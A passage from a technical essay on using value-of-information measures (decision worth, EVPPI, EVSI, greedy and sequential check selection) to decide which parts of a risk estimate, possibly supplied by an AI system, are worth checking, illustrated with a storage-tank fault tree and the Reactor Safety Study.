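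The measure is the value of a different piece of information, namely whether a component's event will happen. Let R be the total risk, t the threshold and x the probability of the event. If the event is certain, the total becomes RAW × R, and if it is impossible, the total becomes R / RRW. When R is below t, the decision maker accepts the risk, and only the news that the event will happen can change this. That news arrives with probability x, so

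decision worth = x (RAW × R − t),

or zero if RAW × R is below the threshold. When R is above t, the decision maker rejects the system, and only the news that the event won't happen can help. The decision worth is then (1 − x)(t − R / RRW), or zero if R / RRW is still above the threshold.

The backup cooling has a RAW of 33.7, so if it were certain to fail, the tank's total would rise to 0.101. Its decision worth is 0.02 × (0.101 − 0.005) = 0.00192, or 1.92 units when multiplied by the 1,000 units that a release costs. A direct calculation gives the same result. In the 2 percent of years when the backup is going to fail, a plant that knew this would pay 5 units to stop instead of an expected 101 to run, and saving 96 units in 2 percent of years averages 1.92 units a year.

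| Component | Total if the event is certain | Decision worth, in units | EVPPI, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: main cooling fails | 0.021 | 1.60 | 0 |
| B: backup cooling fails | 0.101 | 1.92 | 0 |
| C: somebody overfills the tank | 0.0125 | 0.38 | 0 |
| D: automatic shut-off fails | 0.0525 | 0.48 | 0 |
| E: vessel ruptures | 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The cooling systems rank first by decision worth but have an EVPPI of zero, because a failure probability of 0.03 for the backup cooling is tolerable but an actual failure is not. Which measure to use depends on what an engineer can learn from the check. Reading old test records gives information about a probability, so EVPPI applies. An engineer who starts the backup pump might find that it is already broken, and decision worth is closer to the value of that discovery. Decision worth is still an upper limit, because a pump that starts today can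 fail next month.

If the components are independent, a component's decision worth is also an upper limit on its EVPPI, because anyone who knew whether an event would happen would have no further use for its probability. This makes decision worth a good screening test. If the loss from stopping were 50 units instead of 5, A and C would have a decision worth of zero, and checking either one alone would be pointless whatever its stated range. At the actual threshold of 0.005, all five components have a decision worth above zero, so the test rules none of them out.

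Borgonovo and Cillo applied the measure to a model of a pipe break at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in the United States. The model has 48 basic events, all of which have some importance by the usual measures. When the researchers set the threshold somewhat below the calculated risk, making the design unacceptable, only the failure of one pump had a decision worth above zero. The pump would have had to be almost perfectly reliable to make the design acceptable, and no correction a reviewer made to any other single event could reverse the rejection.

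Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018), in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance*, note that analysts use the same importance measures before and after a system is built. Before it is built, however, they also need to know whether one component's failure could change the decision from accept to reject. People who receive an AI system's risk estimate are often at this earlier stage, still deciding whether to go ahead.

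### When the costs are uncertain or disputed

The value of a piece of information depends on costs that somebody has to state, and small changes in those costs can reorder the whole list. The table shows what each piece of information about the tank is worth when only the cost of stopping changes.

| Cost of stopping | A or B | C | D | E | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
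| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

At a cost of 3 units, running and stopping are equally good, so almost any new information would help in choosing between them, and checking either cooling system is worth more than checking the vessel. At 7 units, no single check has any value. Heath and colleagues found that the value of information in the vaccine model also peaks where the preferred option changes.

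Straub and colleagues give a real example, a possible flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria, though the figures come from an unfinished study. The basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of damage, so the model favours building it. Of the three uncertain factors they report, the ratio of indirect to direct damage is the most valuable to learn, and knowing it exactly would be worth €215,000. These results use a discount rate of 2 percent a year. At 1 percent, the case for building is so strong that the value of learning any factor falls to practically zero, although the Sobol indices are the same at both rates.

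The Sobol index doesn't depend on a disputed discount rate, which could be a reason to prefer it, but for the same reason it can't show when further study has become pointless. When a cost is disputed, it is better to calculate the value of each check under several costs and see which checks stay near the top. This takes little extra work, because the simulated risks stay the same and only the comparison between actions changes. If the costs are uncertain and someone could find out more about them, the analyst can treat them as components too. For the tank, asking the accounts department what stopping would cost might be more useful than any engineering check.

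The calculations also treat a loss of 1,000 units as exactly 1,000 times as bad as a loss of 1. Risk-averse people can instead use the gain in expected utility, or the most they should be willing to pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes both measures.

### One estimate for several decisions

A risk estimate may also guide more than one decision. Suppose that a sister plant has an identical tank, relies on the same estimate, and would lose only 3 units, not 5, by stopping. If each check provides the same information about both tanks, its values for the two plants add up. Checking the vessel is then worth 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 units, and checking either cooling system is worth 0 + 0.50 = 0.50. Checking a cooling system is almost as good a choice as checking the vessel, although it is worth nothing to the first plant. The values can be added only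 if the plants' decisions don't affect each other, as they might if one plant had to produce more whenever the other stopped.

Often nobody knows who will use an estimate or what their threshold will be, so one option is to average the value of information over all thresholds. As the cost of stopping rises, the value of learning A climbs from zero at 2 units to 0.50 at 3 and falls back to zero at 4. This traces a triangle with an area of 0.50. The vessel's triangle runs from 2.6 to 6.6 with a peak of 0.36, so its area is 0.72. The ratio of these areas, 1.44, is also the ratio of the two components' first-order Sobol indices. The two ratios match for any choice between running at an uncertain risk and stopping at a fixed cost. If every threshold is equally likely, ranking by average EVPPI is therefore the same as ranking by first-order index.

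Straub and colleagues connect the two measures for decisions about a quantity, such as how much capacity to build. If the loss from a wrong choice grows with the square of the error, a component's EVPPI as a share of the EVPI is exactly its first-order Sobol index. The index is therefore a reasonable default when nobody can name the decision, but EVPPI is the better guide once somebody can.

### When a value of zero depends on a narrow range

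An EVPPI of zero means that no value within the stated range would change the decision, so the result is only as reliable as that range. The only single check with an EVPPI above zero would also drop to zero under the narrower vessel range from the sensitivity analysis (0.0004 or 0.0006).

A wider range can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the backup cooling's failure probability is 0.06, and a 90 percent chance that it is about 0.0156. The average is still 0.02, but learning the true value is now worth 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 units, so checking the backup is more useful than checking the vessel.

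This problem also affects the most reassuring result the method can give, that no input is worth checking. Straub and colleagues compared three sites for Swiss nuclear waste by a single criterion, the chance that erosion exposes the waste within a million years. One site had the lowest probability of exposure for practically every value of the inputs they examined. The value of information was therefore zero for every input, including one with a large Sobol index at each site. The researchers concluded that the model was informative enough and that more data on the inputs wouldn't change the choice. That conclusion is sensible if the input ranges, which came from careful expert elicitation, are wide enough. The same result from a language model's own ranges would be much weaker evidence, since Lorenz and Fritz found that such ranges often miss the true value.

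Checkers can test a zero value of information by comparing the top of each range with the value that would change the decision. A's range ends at 0.15 and the decision changes at 0.20, while B's ends at 0.03 and the decision changes at 0.04. In both cases, the zero is wrong if the estimator set the upper limit a quarter too low. C's range ends at 0.07 and the decision changes at 0.25, while D's ends at 0.015 and the decision changes at 0.05. The zeros for C and D (overfilling and the shut-off) can therefore stay correct despite much larger errors in the ranges than the zeros for A and B (the cooling systems).

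## From a ranking to a plan of checks

The vessel's EVPPI of 0.16 units is the value of a check that is always right. Real inspectors miss some defects and report others that aren't there. Their checks also cost money, and some are useful only in combination with others, so working down a ranking from the top isn't always the best plan.

### Checks that can be wrong

The expected value of sample information, or EVSI, is the average gain from an imperfect check. Its formula is the one for EVPPI with the check's result, y, in place of the component's true value:

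EVSI = minₐ E[C(a, v)] − E[minₐ E[C(a, v) | y]].

The inner average covers every true value that is still possible after the result, weighted by its probability given that result.

Suppose an inspector checks the vessel for the hidden defect. The inspector finds 70 percent of real defects and wrongly reports one in 2 percent of sound vessels. Out of 1,000 such vessels, 100 have the defect and 900 don't, so the inspector reports 70 real defects and 18 false ones, and a report is right about 80 percent of the time. After a report, running the tank has an expected cost of 0.795 × 6.6 + 0.205 × 2.6 = 5.78 units, so the plant stops and saves 0.78 units. The inspector reports a defect in 8.8 percent of cases, so the inspection is worth 0.069 units, less than half the EVPPI.

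| False alarms | Reports that are right | Cost of running after a report | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 6.60 | 0.112 |
| 2% | 80% | 5.78 | 0.069 |
| 5% | 61% | 5.03 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 44% | 4.35 | 0 |

With 10 percent false alarms, the plant should keep running even after the inspector reports a defect, so there is no point in asking the inspector. False alarms matter so much because sound vessels are nine times as common as defective ones. If the false-alarm rate is 5 percent, finding every defect would raise the value of asking from 0.004 to only 0.052, while cutting false alarms to 2 percent would raise it to 0.069.

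A second opinion can make a poor check useful. Suppose two inspectors each have a 10 percent false-alarm rate and make their mistakes independently. If the plant stops only when both report a defect, it catches 49 percent of the defects and stops for only 1 percent of the sound vessels. Together the two inspections are worth 0.057 units, although either alone is worth nothing. If both inspectors relied on the same faulty gauge, the second might add nothing.

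These error rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. There is some evidence of how much people's judgements vary. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, used a survey in which the same people answered 68 questions twice, with an average agreement of 0.817 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. The two expert groups in the malware pilot disagreed widely. But neither result measures how often a reviewer would accept a false probability or reject a correct one.

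A team can measure how often its own reviewers make mistakes by giving them components whose true values it knows. The test needs many components. With 100 correct ones, a 2 percent false-alarm rate would produce about two false alarms and a 5 percent rate about five, which is too close to tell apart reliably. With 500, the expected numbers are 10 and 25, which are easier to tell apart.

*Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a guide for health economists, recommends including any expected measurement bias in the calculation. For example, a reviewer who has already seen the estimator's figure may stay too close to it. If this halved the share of defects found, to 35 percent, and left false alarms at 2 percent, the EVSI would fall from 0.069 to 0.013.

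### Comparing the value with the cost

The expected net benefit of sampling, or ENBS, is the EVSI minus the cost of the check. A check that serves a single decision is worth doing only if its ENBS isn't negative. Rothery and colleagues recommend the design with the highest ENBS. A component's EVPPI is an upper limit on its EVSI, so a planner can discard any check that costs more than the EVPPI, even without knowing how accurate the checker is.

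At $10,000 a unit, the inspection with 2 percent false alarms is worth $688, so at a price of $5,000 it has an ENBS of −$4,312. ENBS can also show how many opinions to pay for. Suppose the less accurate inspectors, with 10 percent false alarms, charge $200 each:

| Inspectors | Plant stops if | EVSI | Cost | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | never | $0 | $200 | −$200 |
| Two | both report a defect | $568 | $400 | $168 |
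| Three | at least two report a defect | $650 | $600 | $50 |

Two inspectors are the best choice, since the third adds only $82 of value for $200.

Rothery and colleagues also count what people lose while they wait for the result. If the tank keeps running during a month-long inspection, the plant loses about a twelfth of the year's possible saving.

### Checks that are worth more together

Each of the two cooling systems has an EVPPI of zero, but exact checks of both are worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 units. There is a one in four chance that both have their higher failure probability, in which case the total is 0.0055 and stopping saves 0.5 units.

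A planner who considers one check at a time can miss checks that are valuable only together. Suppose checking each cooling system costs 0.03 units and inspecting the vessel costs 0.5. The vessel inspection costs more than it could be worth, and no other single check has any value, so the planner would check nothing. Checking both cooling systems would produce a net gain of 0.125 − 0.06 = 0.065 units.

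The same thing can happen when the number of checks is fixed. A greedy rule picks the check that adds the most value, then repeatedly picks the one that adds the most to those already chosen. Suppose the plant can make two checks, and the vessel inspector finds 70 percent of defects with 2 percent false alarms. The greedy rule picks the vessel first, for 0.069 units. Adding either cooling system raises the value to 0.078, because the plant can keep running after a reported vessel defect if that cooling system turns out to be reliable. But checking both cooling systems instead of the vessel is worth 0.125, so the greedy choice achieves only 63 percent of the possible value.

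Checks can also make each other less valuable. If engineers already know whether the vessel has the defect, checking both cooling systems adds only 0.0225 units instead of 0.125. With a sound vessel and two unreliable cooling systems, the total is 0.0051, so stopping saves just 0.1 units. The sum of separate EVPPIs can therefore be too low or too high.

### When picking one check at a time is safe

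Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use a known result about greedy selection that relies on diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that a check never adds more value to a set of checks than to a smaller set contained in it. If this condition holds, extra checks never reduce the value, and all checks cost the same, then greedy selection of L checks achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of the best possible value. This guarantee is 75 percent for two checks and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. It doesn't apply to the tank, where the two-check result is only 63 percent, because the two cooling checks don't have diminishing returns.

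Krause and Guestrin give an even simpler exception. Someone tosses two fair coins and wants to know whether they match. Seeing only one coin leaves the chance of a match at one half, so they have to see both to learn anything about the answer.

They prove that returns do diminish when the observations are independent given the quantities of interest and the aim is to reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy. Independent inspectors' reports on one vessel meet this condition. But the guarantee covers uncertainty about the defect, not the value of the decision, to which the first inspector added nothing and the second added 0.057 units.

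For the tank, greedy selection works better with variance. It picks the vessel and then either cooling system. Exact checks of those two remove 64 percent of the variance, more than any other pair. A planner could use variance to draft a plan, then calculate the decision value of each pair to see whether the plan missed anything. The tank has 10 pairs and an estimate with a hundred components has 4,950, a manageable number with the regression method. It is sensible to start with pairs under the same AND gate.

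In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues also say that greedy methods are known to perform poorly at maximising decision value. They propose selecting checks by a substitute measure that, unlike decision value, has diminishing returns.

### How hard it is to find the best set

The tank has only 32 possible sets of checks, so a computer can try them all. With a hundred components and a budget of ten checks, there are about 17 trillion sets. Krause and Guestrin (2009) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that no shortcut is likely to work for every problem. Even when the links between the variables contain no loops, choosing the best set is NP^PP-complete, which computer scientists believe is much harder than NP-complete. Calculating the decision value of even one set can be intractable in a simple model where one hidden cause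 produces several independent symptoms.

These results concern the worst case, and some structures are much easier. Krause and Guestrin give fast exact methods for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, like the temperature at successive hours. In one experiment, the program could ask experts whether particular positions in a DNA sequence were in a certain type of region. With six questions, the exact method made 25 percent fewer classification errors than greedy selection, although the two scored similarly on the measure they were maximising. In another experiment, the methods chose hours for temperature readings. When they could choose fewer than half the hours, the exact method reduced uncertainty by several percent more than greedy selection. With many readings, the two methods chose almost the same hours.

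When checks take different amounts of time, picking the one with the most value per hour can also waste the time available. Suppose an engineer has ten hours, an exact vessel check takes all ten and is worth 0.16 units, and another check takes one hour and is worth 0.02. The short check has the higher value per hour, but doing it first leaves too little time for the vessel. The 2012 paper avoids this by starting the rule from every set of three checks that fits in the available time and keeping the best result. With diminishing returns, this restores the 63 percent guarantee, but a hundred components have 161,700 possible sets of three.

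### A fixed batch or a sequence

A planner can choose all the checks in advance or let each finding determine the next one. Suppose reading the main cooling's records costs 0.02 units and testing the backup costs 0.12. Doing both costs 0.14, more than the 0.125 they are worth.

Reading the records first is better. Half the time they show that the main cooling has its lower failure probability of 0.05. Testing the backup then can't change the decision, so the engineer can stop. In the other half, the backup test is worth 0.25 units and costs 0.12. On average, this plan gains 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 units and costs 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, for a net gain of 0.045. Testing the backup first would raise the average cost to 0.13, for a net loss of 0.005.

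A good stopping rule has to look more than one check ahead, as this example shows. Neither cooling system is worth checking alone at the start, so an engineer who stops whenever no single check is worth doing on its own would never begin. Krause and Guestrin instead compare stopping now with making the best next check and then acting optimally whatever the result. A computer can solve this by working backwards from the point where the budget runs out. The tank has 243 states to consider, because each of its five components can be unchecked, low or high, and a system with a hundred components would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

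A greedy sequence is much easier to calculate. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2011) extends the idea of diminishing returns to such sequences. If a problem meets the paper's condition, a greedy sequence that reacts to each finding performs nearly as well as the best plan. The cooling checks don't meet it, because the backup test is worth nothing at first but 0.25 units after a bad result for the main cooling.

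A fixed batch can still be the right choice when inspectors have to travel to the plant, or when waiting for each result would take too long. If a single visit to check both cooling systems costs 0.08 units, it costs the same as the sequence does on average and requires only one appointment.

### Dividing repeated checks among components

Sometimes people can run many small checks on one component, such as test starts of a pump. The planner then has to decide how many to run on each component. Ye and colleagues study this problem for AI predictions that people correct by collecting human answers, called labels.

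Their method estimates an average human answer from a large number of AI predictions, then corrects it using a smaller sample with both human and AI answers. Let A be the variance of the human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI predictions, w the importance of the question and c the cost of a label. With n labels, the correction has a variance of A/n, so one more label reduces the weighted error by about wA/n². Dividing by c gives the gain per unit of cost. The best allocation makes this gain equal for all questions, which means that

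n is proportional to √(wA/c).

A question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many labels. Nobody knows these variances in advance, so the program starts with three labels per question and updates its estimates as answers arrive. It gives each new label to the question with the highest estimated gain, after adding a bonus for questions whose variance is still uncertain.

Ye and colleagues tested this on 68 multiple-choice questions, each answered by 651 to 2,058 people. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answer using a profile. The remaining variance ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest.

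With 2,000 or more labels, the method needed 2.5 to 4.5 percent fewer labels than equal allocation to reach the same accuracy. In simulations with larger differences between questions, it needed up to 22.7 percent fewer. When the researchers assigned the real questions artificial importance and cost values that were correlated with difficulty, the method's error was up to 40 percent lower than with equal allocation.

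Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, equal allocation was more accurate, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. If the first few people gave the same answer, the program underestimated the variance and collected too few further labels, even though the estimate for that question was still poor. Someone who can make only one or two checks per component would therefore have little reason to use the adaptive version.

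The square-root rule may still help when the differences in importance are known. Suppose an engineer can look up 100 records, each showing whether a safety device failed on one occasion, and wants the most precise total for the tank. The weight of each device is the square of its Birnbaum importance, and the variance of one record is p(1 − p), where p is the stated failure probability. The rule assigns 56 records to the backup cooling, 24 to the main cooling and 20 to the shut-off. This makes the error variance 19 percent lower than with equal shares, if the stated probabilities are roughly right.

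### Components that people cannot judge

The component that matters most may depend on a concept that nobody at the plant understands. Suppose the estimator gets the vessel's 10 percent chance of a hidden defect from a pattern in sound recordings, and no engineer can say what the pattern means. Krause and Guestrin assign a cost above the budget to any variable that nobody can observe. This keeps an impossible check out of the plan, but the plant still has to decide what to do about the vessel.

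Engineers can first split the component into parts. The vessel's 0.0005 combines three numbers: the chance of a defect, and the rupture probabilities with and without one. People may be able to check both rupture probabilities against accident records, which leaves only the chance of a defect. The other cut sets add up to 0.0025, so the total reaches the decision threshold when

0.0025 + 0.0001 + 0.004 × q = 0.005,

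where q is the chance of a defect. The solution is q = 0.6. The engineers don't have to confirm the 10 percent, only that the true figure is below 60.

They can test this without understanding the pattern by checking its predictions. For example, they could cut open 20 retired vessels whose recordings led the estimator to the same 10 percent figure. If the true rate of defects were 60 percent, the chance of finding five or fewer defective vessels would be less than 0.2 percent. Finding so few would be good evidence for running the tank, unless the retired vessels differ from this one in a way that affects the pattern.

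If there are no vessels to cut open, engineers may be able to set an upper limit on the vessel's annual rupture probability instead. The plant can keep running as long as that probability is below 0.0025. If similar vessels with the same pattern had been in service for a combined 1,200 years without a rupture, the 95 percent upper limit would be about 3 / 1,200 = 0.0025, just low enough to keep the plant running. A few hundred years without a rupture would not be enough.

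When none of this works, the plant can use a cautious value. Treating the vessel as defective raises its rupture probability to 0.0041 and the total to 0.0066, so the plant stops. If the estimator's original figures were right, stopping costs 5 units instead of an expected 3. The extra 2 units, or $20,000, are also a rough limit on what the plant should pay to find a way to check the component.

Cautious values are best kept for the few components that need them. If all five of the tank's components had their high values, the total would be 0.00965, almost twice the threshold, but the chance of that combination is only about 0.6 percent.

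## What a ranking cannot show when the estimate itself is wrong

A cautious value protects the plant only against errors in listed components. Importance measures, variance shares and information values are all calculated from the estimator's own events, fault tree and numbers, and even an honest estimator can get these wrong. It can leave out an event, miss a connection between two events, or give values that rank the components in the wrong order.

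### Events that nobody listed

If an event isn't in the fault tree, it has no importance score, so a ranking can't direct a checker to it. Suppose the estimator never considered that an earthquake could break the tank's outlet pipe. The stated total is 0.003 per year and the decision threshold is 0.005, a gap of 0.002, so the plant should stop if earthquakes strong enough to break the pipe happen more often than once in 500 years.

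Omitting the earthquake makes the total too low but leaves the listed components in the right order, because the earthquake causes a release by itself. Omitting an event that acts together with a listed one can also change the order. Suppose a contaminated delivery makes the chemical heat up too fast for the backup cooling to cope alone, and this happens once in 25 years. A release then happens if the main cooling fails in the same year. The missing cut set has a probability of 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.004, so the true total is 0.007. The main cooling's true FV is 0.86 and the backup's is 0.29, although both are 0.67 in the original list.

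Engineers argued about omissions like these after the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. The study's analysts selected a fairly small number of accident sequences that they considered important for the risk of a core melt, out of an enormous number of possible ones. In 1977 the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis of the University of California.

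Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that no fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense. Analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that the omitted events add little to the risk. The group called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. For the tank, a smaller increase, of two-thirds, is enough to change the decision.

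The group was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed, and its members disagreed about how much else might be missing. Since 1975, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double or triple the risk. There had also been no clear warning of an unforeseen accident in several hundred reactor-years of operation, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members therefore thought that missing sequences would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Operating experience alone puts an upper limit on the chance of a core melt, and Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the chance was much lower than that limit. His doubt seems reasonable, because even 300 reactor-years without a core melt only rule out rates above about 1 in 100 a year.

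*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results understated the risk by a factor of less than 4, if at all, and probably overstated it. EPRI's reviews and the Lewis group agreed on most issues but disagreed about the direction of the error.

The NRC's chairman then sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) saying that the commission did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The commission still allowed its staff to use such models to compare the importance of accident sequences where the data were adequate. Such comparisons are sensible with omissions like the earthquake, which don't affect the order of the listed components, but not with ones like the contaminated delivery.

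The commission also told its staff to examine fires, earthquakes, common-cause failures and peer review of risk models. In 1989 the NRC published a draft study of five plants that updated and extended the 1975 work, and asked for a peer review of the draft. The procedure for sorting plant equipment now has separate assessments for fires and earthquakes. These steps address known gaps, but they can't establish that a list is complete.

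### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose that the tank's two cooling systems run off one power supply, which has a 0.005 chance of failing during the year. That raises the total risk from 0.003 to about 0.008, so running the tank has an expected loss of 8 units and the plant should stop running it. In the earlier example, the supply had a 0.001 chance of failing and raised the total to 0.004, which was still below the threshold. All five of the original components can be correct, but the list omits the power supply, which would account for 63 percent of the risk if it were included.

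Checking the cooling systems separately might not reveal the problem. Suppose the stated values of 0.10 and 0.02 come from complete records that already include power failures. Both values are right, but the systems fail together in about 0.64 percent of years, not 0.2 percent, and the true total is about 0.0074. A checker who verified both values would become more confident in the estimate's wrong total.

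The two records still limit how wrong the estimate can be. The probability of a joint failure is 0.002 if the systems fail independently, and it is at most 0.02 because they can't fail together more often than the backup fails. If the shared causes only make joint failures more likely, the total could therefore be between 0.003 and 0.021. The total reaches the threshold when the backup fails in 4 percent of the years in which the main cooling fails. With the shared power supply, the backup fails in 6.4 percent of those years.

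Engineers could look for this pattern in the records, but ten tanks would have only about ten main cooling failures in ten years. They would probably find the shared supply much sooner by checking a wiring diagram.

Even when analysts know that failures are connected, they can find it hard to estimate how strongly. The *Reactor Safety Study* needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down a reactor, would all fail. The chance that any one rod would fail was one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1 percent of the cases where one does, the chance is one in a million. The study used the geometric mean of these two figures, which is one in a billion. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, which is 500 times as high.

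Lewis and colleagues considered this procedure unacceptably arbitrary. They recommended stating a range when the data can't support a single number, and using that range in the rest of the calculation. This is more honest, but a range may not settle the decision, as the tank's range of 0.003 to 0.021 shows.

The same problem affects models of AI risk. Jackson and colleagues say that most of these models assume their factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection.

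In a fault tree, checkers can ignore most of the possible connections between components. The total is at most the sum of the cut sets' probabilities, so a connection can raise that sum only if it makes events in the same cut set more likely to happen together. For the tank, this leaves two of the ten pairs: the two cooling systems, and overfilling with the shut-off. If a hundred components formed 50 separate cut sets of two, a checker would ask about 50 pairs instead of 4,950.

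### Wrong values that reorder the list

The total can be nearly right even when the ranking is badly wrong. Suppose the main cooling's true failure probability is 0.03, not the estimated 0.10, and the true probability of overfilling is 0.15, not the estimated 0.05. The errors mostly cancel out, so the true total is 0.0026 instead of 0.003, but the importance measures change much more.

| Component | FV, stated values | FV, true values | Birnbaum, stated values | Birnbaum, true values |
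|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main cooling fails | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B: backup cooling fails | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| C: somebody overfills the tank | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D: automatic shut-off fails | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| E: vessel ruptures | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1 | 1 |

A checker who starts with the backup cooling finds that its value is right, and the ranking stays wrong. Starting with the main cooling is better, because correcting its value to 0.03 moves the shut-off above the backup cooling in the ranking by Birnbaum importance. Recalculating the ranking after each check therefore helps only once a check has found an error.

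The reverse can also happen. If the estimator had understated all five probabilities by a factor of three, the cooling systems would still rank first by FV, but the true total would be 0.024, eight times the stated total.

### Probabilities supplied by language models

*Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested how good a language model's starting values are. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event's probability depends on the events that point to it. The researchers gave eight language models the structure of each of 80 published networks, from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. The models had to supply all the probabilities, which the researchers compared with the published ones.

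Most of the models came closer to the published values than a uniform guess, which gives every outcome the same probability. Asking about each outcome separately and then rescaling the answers to sum to one usually worked better than asking for all the probabilities at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with fairly predictable outcomes but worst of the language models on the least predictable ones, which suggests overconfidence. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better.

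A uniform guess is an easy baseline for a risk estimate to beat. It gives an event that either happens or doesn't a probability of 0.5, which is not a plausible failure probability for a safety device. The study measures error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode the real outcomes using the wrong probabilities. This measure also gives little weight to mistakes about rare events. If the true probability is 0.01 and the model's estimate is 0.001, the divergence is 0.02 bits. If the true probability is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.6, it is 0.12 bits, nearly six times as much, although the tenfold error about the rare event could matter far more to a plant.

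The models generally did well, but not on the network that predicts industrial dust explosions, which is the one most similar to the tank. Nafar and colleagues say that beating a uniform guess doesn't make a model's probabilities suitable for safety-critical use, and that people should treat them only as initial estimates. The study can't show whether a model would have left out an event, because the researchers supplied the structure. They also didn't test whether the probabilities would rank components correctly.

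The researchers also combined the models' answers with data. Their formula treats a stated probability q as if it came from α earlier observations. If an event then happens c times in n real observations, the new estimate is

p = (αq + c) / (α + n).

Networks built from GPT-4o's answers and three data samples were closer to the published ones than networks built from 30 samples alone, but giving the model's answers too much weight made the results worse. For the tank, suppose engineers make 20 test starts of the backup cooling and see 2 failures. If they count the estimator's 0.02 as 50 earlier starts with 1 failure, the new estimate is 3 / 70 = 0.043 and the total is 0.0053, just above the threshold. If they count it as 200 starts, the estimate is 0.027 and the total is 0.0037, below the threshold. The decision depends on how much the engineers trust the estimator.

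### Checking the structure before the numbers

A sensible first step is to compare the fault tree with the real plant, because an error in the tree can make every score wrong. The engineer can check whether the events under each AND gate share a power supply, a location, a maintenance crew or anything else that could cause them together.

The tree may also describe a different plant from the one being assessed. The *Reactor Safety Study* examined two reactors in detail and applied the results to about a hundred. But many of the others lacked an automatic pump trip that reduced the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of ten. A language model could make a similar mistake by describing a typical storage tank instead of the one on the site.

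A second person can also list hazards before seeing the estimator's list, and comparing the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both people missed. Suppose the estimator lists 20 ways in which a release could happen, the second person lists 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 60 percent of the estimator's hazards, so their 15 are perhaps 60 percent of all hazards, which would make 25 in total. Together the lists contain 23, so about two are probably missing. This calculation assumes that the two lists are independent. If both people tend to overlook the same hazards, the number missing will be higher. The calculation also doesn't measure how likely the missing hazards are.

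In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a more systematic way to search for the risks of AI systems. They argue that a fault tree of parts is often not enough, because an AI system can fail in new ways and people can't easily divide it into parts with known failure rates. Assessors instead work through four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect.

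Jackson and colleagues describe the search in more detail. Assessors consider how these aspects interact, and look for hazards from both the system's competence and its incompetence. They trace paths forward from the system's characteristics to possible harms, and backward from harms to the characteristics that could cause them. They then place each risk in a broad band of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions.

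Tracing backward would also help with the tank. Someone who starts with a release and asks what could stop all cooling at once may well think of the power supply. But a search by category can miss a hazard that doesn't fit the categories, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that no current method can completely guarantee safety.

### Comparing the total with experience

People can also look for omissions by comparing the estimated total with how often the harmful event has happened. If similar tanks had run for a combined 600 years without a release, the 95 percent upper limit on the yearly risk would be about 3 / 600 = 0.005. This would be good evidence for running the tank, because the record would include releases from any cause, listed or not.

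The NRC's staff made a comparison like this for emergency shutdown systems. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found the system inoperable, the only such failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, a failed system would go unnoticed for about two weeks. The chance that it would not work when needed was therefore about 1/659 × 2/52 = 0.00006, four to five times the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate. But with only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. The study's estimate is within that range, so the comparison gave a reason to look again at the shutdown system but did not prove the estimate wrong.

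### Reranking with altered values

A checker can test a ranking by changing the estimator's values and recalculating it, as nuclear plants do when they rerun their models with different rates of human error. Changing one value at a time may not be enough. If any one of the tank's probabilities is three times too high or too low, the cooling systems still rank first by FV. But they no longer rank first if the main cooling's probability is three times too high and overfilling's is three times too low.

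If each of the five probabilities can be a third of its stated value, equal to it or three times as high, the cooling systems rank first by FV in 180 of the 243 combinations, or 74 percent. A checker could reasonably start with the cooling systems, but should also look at overfilling, the shut-off and the vessel if the budget allows.

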